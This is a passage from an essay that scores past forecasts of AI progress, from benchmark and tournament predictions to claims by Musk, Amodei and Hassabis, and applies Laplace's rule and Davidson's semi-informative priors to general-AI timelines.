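People who cite this contest usually give only the first two rows. The error on MATH is very large, but it depended on a single model. Google's Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50% just as the forecast period ended, and a month earlier the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecasters' range was still far too narrow, since they treated a jump like that as almost impossible. This was partly because Hypermind's software limited how wide a forecast could be. But one forecaster, commenting on *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt's review of these results, thought the MATH score would very likely have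 been above his 95th percentile even without the limit.

Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result, 86.4%, at the 66th. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) presents both figures as evidence that forecasters underestimated progress again, but the MATH result was slightly below Steinhardt's median forecast.

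The crowd on Metaculus did about as well as Steinhardt. Hypermind's forecasters did worst, mainly because of MMLU. In July 2022 their median forecast for 2023 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated then that combining two published methods would already give 74.2%. He thinks the experts improved partly because their new forecasts were formal and had a little money at stake, while those from the year before were remarks he had heard in hallways. Two benchmarks in one year are too little evidence to show which kinds of forecaster deserve weight on longer-range questions. Sarma and colleagues want regular tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away to find out.

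Outsiders were also forecasting results that a few people already knew. One forecaster who commented on Steinhardt's post did not answer the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for many months.

### The 2022 tournament

Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament last updated their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Four of the questions with known answers were about AI's test results. One was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, where models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems in July 2025, enough for a gold medal. The other three were about MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of understanding long texts). The probabilities below come from the Forecasting Research Institute, and the Brier scores are calculated from them.

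| Outcome | Superforecasters | Brier score | Domain experts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| MATH | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25.0% | 0.56 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.82 | 24.6% | 0.58 |

Always answering 50% would score 0.25, but that is too strict a standard here because each question is worded around what actually happened. If the probabilities are for a result at least as good as the actual one, at least as soon, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's answers would be spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and would score 1/3 on average. The superforecasters' 0.82 is still far worse. Their median year for the Olympiad gold was 2035, ten years too late, and the experts' was 2030.

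Some people who thought about AI full-time didn't do much better. In a public bet recorded in 2022, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of a gold medal by the end of 2025 at 8%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected more sudden progress, put it at 16% or higher. Christiano's forecast scores 0.85. Yudkowsky's scores 0.71 if he meant exactly 16%, and less if he meant a higher probability (lower scores are better).

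Across all 38 resolved questions, which included some on weapons and energy, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. Neither the typical individual in either group nor the groups' combined forecasts beat a rule that simply continued the current trend. The forecasters weren't pessimists about technology, either. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

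### Forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, invited people to forecast the year. Epoch AI gives the results for the 421 who took part:

| Question | Latest value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the level of a human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
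| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two benchmark forecasts were almost exact, and the worst, for Cybench, was 20 points too low. Some forecasters hadn't extrapolated the trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing scores that made their models look dangerous.

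The forecast of 88% for SWE-bench Verified was too high. This puzzled Epoch AI, which doubted that faulty questions had held scores down to about 80%, but they may well have. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems and reported in February 2026 that the tests for at least 59.4% of those 138 rejected correct answers. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A perfect programmer who hadn't seen the expected answers might therefore have scored only about 84%, and 88% would have been hard to reach without seeing them.

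The revenue forecast was nearly 50% too low, partly because its starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, which was out of date. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Even from that total, the two- to threefold growth that many forecasters assumed would have given at most $19 billion, but revenue grew 4.8 times.

Participants also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the average Brier score was 0.26, no better than guessing. (It dropped a fourth category, persuasion.)

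These forecasters were not typical, since half of them expected HLMI by 2030 and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would turn out extremely badly. Although they expected such fast progress, they underestimated sales by half. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three of the project's employees who took part under their own names came 10th, 16th and 41st of 413. Each did worst on a benchmark where he had expected progress to be faster than it was.

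### Results for 2026 so far

The AI Digest's survey for 2026 can't be scored until the year ends, but the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel already seems to have underestimated the pace of progress in two of its forecasts.

In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the top score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%. However, a reader noted that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Four earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. The 2026 forecast was too low by about three problems, which is a real miss but a much less dramatic one than the percentages suggest.

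In its survey of April and May 2026, the panel also forecast the longest METR time horizon, at 80% success, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours 6 minutes. With more than seven months of the year left, that was already above the public's median and had almost reached the other two.

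Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months takes about 1.2 doublings, or one every seven months. The experts in effect extended the slow trend since 2019, even though METR had already published a much faster trend for recent models. They were also unlucky, because METR had tested Mythos Preview in March, before the survey opened. The final answer may also be uncertain, because METR has few long tasks.

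### AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027* is the most prominent forecast to have overestimated the pace of progress. It predicted that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score at the end of the year was 80.9%. It also predicted a score of 65% on OSWorld by mid-2025, which agents passed only later that year.

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the 2025 predictions in its AI 2027 scenario and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. It later revised the figure to nearer 75%. The scenario, published in April 2025, predicted a superhuman coder 23 months later, in March 2027. At a steady 65% of the predicted pace, reaching that milestone would take 35 months, until March 2028, and at 75% about 31 months, until November 2027. Those dates are probably too early even if the percentages are right, because the scenario relies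 on AI speeding up its own development, and a slower start delays the speed-up too.

Progress at 65% of the predicted pace is a good result so far for a scenario that many readers considered absurd. It is weak evidence about the central claim, because the scenario placed all of its dramatic events in 2027.

### Musk and the self-driving car

Elon Musk's record is much worse. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists six of his:

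| Forecast | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A Tesla drives itself across the United States | End of 2017 | A Tesla owner reported such a drive, under his supervision, about eight years late |
| A million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 | None that year |
| Full self-driving, hands off | 2020 | Drivers still had to supervise |
| AI "vastly smarter" than people | Mid-2025 | Not on most readings |
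| AI smarter than any single person | End of 2025 | Not on most readings |
| Robotaxis without supervision in Austin | June 2025 | Launched with Tesla staff in the cars |

The two forecasts about intelligence are harder to score than the others because Musk didn't specify a test for them. By late 2025, AI could beat almost anyone at competition mathematics but still couldn't do many ordinary office jobs unaided.

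John Zimmer, then president of the ride company Lyft, also misjudged self-driving cars. In 2016 he predicted that they would provide most Lyft rides within five years and that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025. Waymo, a sister company of Google, did open a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. So a forecast that some company would have self-driving cars operating somewhere by 2020 would have been correct, but forecasts about millions of cars, or most rides, were wrong by many years.

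### Amodei on AI-written code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months (by September 2025) and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months (by March 2026). The accuracy of these forecasts depends on whose code he meant.

If he meant all the code programmers produce, he was clearly wrong. Keenable cites later estimates that AI wrote around 25–30% of the code at major companies, though companies count AI-written code differently.

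Amodei was closer if he meant code at Anthropic. He claimed in October 2025 that the forecast had come true there and at some companies it worked with. But Anthropic has since reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026. Anthropic would presumably have said so if the share had passed 90%, so the forecast seems to have been still unmet on this measure eight months after the deadline. It could have been true earlier for particular teams, or if throwaway scripts are counted.

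A third reading is that AI would be able to write 90% of the code if programmers let it. That capability forecast may have been about right, but Amodei said AI would be doing the writing. None of these readings is about jobs. Amodei said in the same conversation that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, and they may still do most of the thinking even if they type only a tenth of the lines.

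### Sceptics with dates

Sceptics seldom attach dates to their claims, so fewer of their forecasts can be scored. One exception is a bet the economist Bryan Caplan made in January 2023. After ChatGPT got a D on his midterm exam, he bet Matthew Barnett that no AI would get A's on five of six of his exams before 2029. Two months later GPT-4 got an A. Caplan had won all his earlier bets, but said he expected to lose this one.

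Gary Marcus's forecasts have been more accurate. At the start of 2025 he predicted that there would be no AGI that year, that AI developers would make little or no profit and that AI agents would remain unreliable. The first two predictions were right, and the third was right for most kinds of work. He had also offered Musk a million-dollar bet against AI becoming smarter than any single person by the end of 2025, but Musk didn't accept. These were good predictions, although it is usually fairly safe to predict that AGI won't arrive in a given year.

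Graders can misjudge a forecast by misstating it. In his January 2018 list of dated predictions, the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that by 2020 the popular press would start running stories that the era of deep learning was over. Keenable counts him among those who were too pessimistic, on the grounds that he predicted the era itself would end by 2020. His actual prediction came true in January 2019, when *MIT Technology Review* ran such a story, although the stories were wrong about deep learning.

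The statistician and forecaster Nate Silver probably overestimated how long AI would take to match the best human forecasters. He said 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* At the time, the best model the institute had tested had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). By 2026, the institute reported that models had likely caught up, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The margins of error are wide, and a new round with superforecasters is due in autumn 2026, but Cowen's forecast looks much closer than Silver's.

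### Are benchmark forecasts too slow and deployment forecasts too fast?

This is a common reading of the record, and its first half has decent support. The panels above produced 14 benchmark forecasts whose medians can be compared with the results: Steinhardt's four for 2022, the tournament's four (counting the Olympiad), the AI Digest's five and LiveCodeBench Pro. Twelve were too slow and two were too fast. Three of the twelve were almost exact, so only nine were clearly too slow.

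Those nine are far from independent. MATH and MMLU each appear twice, and nearly all nine reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than outsiders expected. The 2016 survey doesn't fit the pattern, since half of the milestones that researchers gave at least a 50% chance were not reached on time. The AI Digest's results for 2025 suggest that the bias has shrunk among people who follow AI closely.

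The claim that deployment forecasts are too fast rests mostly on forecasts by famous individuals. Musk, Zimmer, Amodei (on the broad reading) and Hinton (on radiology) all expected people to use AI sooner than they did. All except Hinton ran companies that stood to gain from optimism, whereas the benchmark forecasts came from panels with no product to sell. The difference between the two sets of forecasts may therefore come from who made them. Musk, for example, was too fast in his forecasts about intelligence as well as cars.

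A better test would compare the same people's forecasts on both kinds of question. The AI Digest's survey comes closest, and it suggests the opposite. Its panel was about right on benchmarks but greatly underestimated revenue, which measures how much people pay to use AI. This is a large exception, though it rests on a single year of revenue.

The pattern also depends partly on which forecasts are counted. Keenable found that 42 of its 44 missed predictions were too optimistic, but it included only forecasts whose deadlines had passed unmet, which excluded almost all forecasts that were too pessimistic. For example, a forecast that an event would happen in 2035 misses no deadline if the event happens in 2025. These panels were also never asked how many people would be using a chatbot by early 2023, and their answers would surely have been too low.

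Benchmarks also have a selection effect. Researchers build them from problems that current models fail, and companies then work to raise the scores. Tests that companies ignore attract fewer forecasts. Angry Birds is the exception, an ignored test that was included in a survey. Researchers in 2016 were 90% sure that AI would beat the best players by 2022, but Alexander found no report of this when he checked in 2023.

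Forecasts for the 2016 milestones tended to be too late for text, code and mathematics, and too early for machines that act in the physical world, such as laundry robots and cars. The video game milestones also came late, although they involve no physical action. This may be because laboratories moved their money and staff to language models, which researchers in 2016 could not have foreseen.

People seem to forecast best when there is a recent trend to extend. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), Miles Brundage scored his forecasts at 0.22, slightly better than chance. He found that he did best where he could extrapolate numbers and worst where he relied on a few enthusiastic experts or on a sense that a field was hot. The State of AI Report, an annual review by investors, has graded 57 of its own one-year predictions. It counts 30 as hits and 8 as partly right, and says that its misses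 were more often about timing than direction. In 2023, for example, it predicted that within a year someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model, which proved too early. It doesn't attach probabilities to its predictions, so the hit rate can't show whether it was overconfident.

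## Do past failures count against today's forecasts?

Anyone who forecasts general AI within a few years is likely to hear that people have been saying this since the 1950s. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. For decades, people have predicted general AI within about twenty years.
2. They were wrong.
3. Today's forecasters are no better placed than they were.
4. So forecasts that general AI will come soon deserve little belief.

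The conclusion could mean that forecasters' predictions are a poor reason to expect general AI soon, or that general AI probably won't come soon. The argument gives some reason to distrust forecasters, but almost none to think that general AI is far away.

### Have people always said twenty years?

Some evidence suggests that forecasters keep putting human-level AI about the same distance away. About a third of the expert predictions that Armstrong and Sotala studied put it 16 to 25 years ahead. Under Platt's Law, named after the writer Charles Platt, AI is always forecast to be thirty years away. Astral Codex Ten reports that Matthew Barnett tested the law on past predictions and got a median of 25 years, but only after dropping every date beyond 2100, a cut-off he admitted was arbitrary. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* found a correlation of only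 0.13 between the date of a prediction and the number of years until AI was expected, so the expected wait did not shrink as time passed. Most of those predictions were recent, though, so they are weak evidence about long-run trends.

Past forecasts also came from a narrow group of people. Muehlhauser found that 46 of 65 forecasts made by individuals came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and a series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. A search through other social networks might have found forecasts with quite different dates.

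AI researchers also did not consistently promise general AI during this period. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to one narrow job. One of them, R1, configured customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and saved it an estimated $40 million a year. In 1984, near the height of this boom, senior researchers held a panel to warn against inflated expectations and introduced the term "AI winter" for the collapse they feared. John McCarthy, who had helped to propose the Dartmouth workshop, guessed in 1977 that general AI would take "five to 500 years". The median answer in Michie's 1972 poll was fifty years. "Always twenty years away" is therefore an exaggeration, although it fits some of the most famous forecasts.

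### What the failures show

By most definitions, general AI has not arrived, so every forecast that it would arrive by a date now past has failed. The failure rate would be 100% whether general AI were one year away or three centuries away, because all such forecasts fail until it first arrives. The 15 expired predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's collection are therefore not 15 separate pieces of evidence that general AI is distant.

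Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* points out that people also made mistaken forecasts about earlier inventions, some too early and some too late. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew in 1903.

Suppose that AI experts really would say "twenty years" whatever the truth. A reader who gives general AI a 15% chance of arriving within twenty years then hears an expert say it will. If the expert had a 90% chance of saying so whether or not general AI was near, the reader's new probability should be

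(0.15 × 0.9) / (0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.9) = 0.15

which is what she started with. A thermometer stuck at 20 °C gives no reason to think it's warm outside, and no reason to think it's cold. The expert's statement would be evidence against general AI coming soon only if experts said "twenty years" more often when it was far away than when it was near, and nobody has shown that they do. If they say it slightly more often when it is near, say 50% of the time instead of 35%, the reader should go from 15% to 20%.

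Yudkowsky used the same reasoning against Cotra's 2020 forecast, whose median was 32 years ahead. He wrote that somebody would publish another thirty-year estimate two years before the end of the world, which he expects AI to cause, and that it would be "exactly as informative then as it is now". He nevertheless guessed that AI would arrive well before 2050.

AI researchers have recently shortened their forecasts instead of repeating the same number of years. In AI Impacts' surveys, their median estimate of the wait for high-level machine intelligence fell by more than half between 2016 and 2024. They may have been responding to real progress or to the excitement over ChatGPT.

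### Seventy years without success

The absence of general AI is still evidence, and a rule devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace offers one way to measure it. Laplace asked how confident people should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) explains how to apply Laplace's answer to AI.

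One simple estimate treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing general AI. It assumes that, before any research is done, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *N* failed years, the chance of success in the next one is then 1 / (*N* + 2). This is the same as adding two imaginary years to the record, one a success and one a failure, and taking the share of successes.

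Counting from the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, researchers have gone 70 years without success, so the chance for the coming year is 1/72. The chance that all of the next ten years fail is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81 ≈ 0.88

which leaves about 12% for general AI by 2036. For *k* years the formula is *k* / (*N* + 1 + *k*).

The answer depends heavily on the starting year. Davidson tried 1800, 1956 and 2000. The table updates his calculations from those starting years and adds one from 2012.

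| Start counting from | Failed years | Chance in the next ten years | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800, the Industrial Revolution | 226 | 4% | 2253 |
| 1956, the Dartmouth workshop | 70 | 12% | 2097 |
| 2000, when computing power to match the brain became affordable | 26 | 27% | 2053 |
| 2012, when deep learning took over image recognition | 14 | 40% | 2041 |

People who think researchers have been working on the same problem all along should count the failures since 1956, while those who think only deep learning ever had a chance of producing general AI should ignore most of them. The rule can't be used to decide which view is right.

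The rule is also seriously flawed because it starts out too optimistic. In 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of general AI within a year and 91% within ten, which is more optimistic than Herbert Simon was. If each trial lasts a month instead of a year, the chance for the first ten years rises to 99%. The length of a trial hardly matters now, because monthly trials still give about 12% for the next decade. But ambitious research projects seldom succeed in their first year, and the rule's early optimism will still make its forecasts too high after 70 failures.

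### Davidson's refinement

Davidson replaced the initial 50% with a lower figure, based on how long comparable projects have taken. His comparisons included 11 major advances in science and technology, which took a median of 75 years to complete, and inventions that transformed work and society. He settled on a 1-in-300 chance of general AI in the first year, with a preferred range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and called all the arguments behind these numbers fairly weak. He called the result a semi-informative prior because it uses some general knowledge about research projects but none about how close AI is to the goal.

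If the first year's chance is 1/*M*, the chance after *N* failures is 1 / (*M* + *N*), and the chance of success within the next *k* years is

k / (M + N + k − 1)

General AI has a 2.6% chance of arriving in the next ten years if *M* = 300, 5.6% if *M* = 100, and 0.9% if *M* = 1,000.

Counting by years gives 1960, when few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2026. Davidson also counted trials by the growth in researchers' total working time and by the growth in computing power used to develop AI. Both were growing quickly, so more of these trials fit into the coming years. His central estimates for general AI between 2021 and 2036 were 4% by calendar year, 8% by researchers' time and 15% by computing power. After combining these estimates and allowing a 10% chance that general AI is impossible, he settled on 8% and considered anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

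The failures also have little effect in Davidson's calculation. The chance of general AI arriving in a single year starts at 1/300, and 70 failures reduce it to 1/370, a drop of about a fifth. Someone who gives general AI less than about 5% by 2036 must be relying mainly on a belief that the problem was always likely to take hundreds or thousands of years. They may be right, but they need a better reason for that belief than the failures since 1956.

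Davidson deliberately left out evidence about what AI can already do. In 2021 he thought this made his probabilities too high for the next few years, since the best systems were far from general AI. The omission now probably makes them too low, because AI can do many tasks that were beyond it then.

### Who makes forecasts, and which ones get published

People who expect rapid progress in AI are more likely to make a career of it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats the gap of about two decades between the dates predicted by AGI researchers and by other AI researchers as roughly the largest this selection bias could be. AI and AGI researchers made 29 of the 41 public predictions since 2000 in its data, so any bias they share affects the whole collection.

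Early dates are also more likely to reach the public. A book about the coming of AI is easier to sell than one explaining that little will happen for a century. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* uses a hypothetical example to show how even careful collectors can miss the late dates. Ten people write books about life in 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 discuss it, and a collector records their dates. The other five have no reason to mention it. The MIRI collection has a similar gap in its record of a bet between Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor over whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. It recorded Kurzweil's "yes" as a prediction but left out Kapor's "no".

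Predicting early dates also helps company heads raise money. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict.

Other people have reasons to give late dates or none. Doctors may doubt that software can replace them partly because they would lose income if it did. AI researchers have had their reputations to protect. Drew McDermott, who chaired the 1984 panel, wrote in 1976 that AI had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". In those years, researchers who thought general AI was near had good reason to keep quiet, so the published record may understate how many of them there were.

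AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that the median date is less than a decade earlier in volunteered statements than in surveys, and that choosing forecasters from an optimistic group moves the dates around two decades earlier. It found little sign of other large biases, and concluded that AI predictions are less reliable than many other kinds but "still potentially fairly informative".

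Adding these decades to every new forecast would be a mistake. AI Impacts estimated them when typical dates were decades away, and optimism may shorten a predicted wait by a proportion rather than a fixed number of years. Measured from 2010, the median date from AGI researchers (2033) was 23 years away, and the median from other AI researchers (2051) was 41 years away. Stretching a four-year forecast in the same proportion makes it about seven years, while adding two decades makes it 24. No good evidence favors either correction, and part of the gap between the groups may not be bias.

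### When to trust expert judgment

Armstrong and Sotala drew on research by the psychologists James Shanteau, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein to list the conditions under which experts judge well. These include feedback and repetition. A weather forecaster has both, because she finds out the next day whether she was right about rain and then predicts again. Forecasts of when general AI will arrive meet few of the conditions, while short-range forecasts of benchmark results meet more.

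| Experts tend to judge well when | Date of general AI | Benchmark score a year from now |
|---|---|---|
| They soon learn whether they were right | Not for years or decades | Yes |
| They judge similar cases repeatedly | No, it happens once | Yes, though benchmarks change |
| They agree on what they are judging | No, definitions differ | Mostly |
| They can split the problem into parts | Partly, but some parts may be unknown | Usually |
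| They have reliable aids, such as a tested formula | No | Past scores give a trend |

Armstrong and Sotala found only one condition that clearly favoured forecasters of general AI, which was that people expect them to make some errors.

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who later identified superforecasters, ran the best-known test of expert forecasting. From the 1980s onwards, he collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he reported that the average expert did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. Experts who drew on many ideas and readily admitted doubt did better than those who explained everything by one big theory. The experts whom journalists consulted most often tended to do worse, which is another reason not to give extra weight to dates forecast by famous people.

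Tetlock's later tournaments had more encouraging results. Some people were consistently accurate, and training, teamwork and frequent small revisions all improved accuracy. But most of those questions had answers within about a year, and much less is known about longer forecasts. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found it difficult to learn much from old forecasts of ten years or more, because many were too vague to score and the facts needed to check others were hard to find.

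AI forecasters can get feedback sooner if they choose questions with shorter deadlines. Open Philanthropy (2023) reviewed 111 questions about AI that it had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. Forecasters can learn from such answers whether they are overconfident or keep underestimating benchmark scores, and adjust, but they still won't learn whether high scores mean that general AI is close.

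### Trends then and now

Some of the failed forecasts were based on measured trends, as defenders of short timelines often say today's are. In 1988 Hans Moravec extrapolated computing power to predict human-level AI for 2010. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky has an imaginary Moravec defend his date by pointing to a "surprisingly regular" graph of computing power.

The trend continued, and computers were vastly more powerful by 2010. Moravec's mistake was to assume that human-level programs would follow once the hardware was fast enough. Forecasters today also have to get from a trend to general AI, but they have better evidence and so less to guess. Moravec had a graph of hardware at a time when no program could hold an ordinary conversation, while METR measures how well AI does tasks that people are paid to do. Still, nobody has a tested method for turning that evidence into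 a date.

Today's trends may be more fragile in one respect than Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Armstrong and Sotala suggest testing a trend by asking whether it would have survived if history had gone slightly differently. They thought Moore's law needed little more than a market economy and no major catastrophe. The recent growth in AI's computing power also needs investors to keep paying for much larger training runs, and it would look very different if they had lost interest in 2023.

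Holden Karnofsky, then chief executive of Open Philanthropy, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the resemblance between Cotra's forecast and earlier failures did little to undermine hers. Later events partly support him. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's error about algorithms made her date some twenty years too late. If so, a reader who had moved her date later because AI forecasters are always too optimistic would have made it less accurate.

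### Checking a new forecast

Demis Hassabis's forecast of a 50% chance of general AI by about 2030 is a good one to examine. Unlike many such claims, it includes a probability, and its date is at the late end of the one to four years that Sarma and colleagues say some AI laboratory leaders expect.

Success is less clearly defined. Hassabis requires general AI to have all human cognitive abilities but hasn't tied that standard to a test, so people could still disagree in 2030 about whether he was right.

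If we count from 1956, Laplace's rule gives a 4/75 chance, or about 5%, of general AI in the next four years, compared with Hassabis's 50%. To get from 5% to 50%, he needs evidence that is about 18 times as likely if general AI arrives within four years as if it doesn't. If we count from 2012, the rule gives 21%, and evidence about four times as likely would be enough. Recent progress could plausibly supply a factor of four. A factor of 18 is much harder to justify, because people would also expect rapid progress on benchmarks if general AI were ten or fifteen years away.

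It also matters whether the forecast depends on a new idea. Hassabis has said that general AI may need one or two more breakthroughs, so he is partly predicting when someone will make them. Trends in computing power are little help with that. He also runs Google's AI laboratory, which benefits if people believe general AI is near. This is a reason to rely more on his evidence than his confidence, but it doesn't make his date wrong.

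Hassabis's past forecasts count in his favour. He says that when he and his colleagues founded DeepMind in 2010, they expected the work to take about twenty years. If he remembers correctly, his predicted date has stayed near 2030 while the time remaining has fallen from twenty years to four. I. J. Good's predicted date, by contrast, moved from 1978 to 1994 in eight years.

Readers can keep watching for such a shift. A small shift would be reasonable, since a median forecast tends to move later as years pass without success. But if Hassabis still puts general AI four years away in 2028, and again in 2030, then either progress isn't bringing it closer or his date never depended much on progress.
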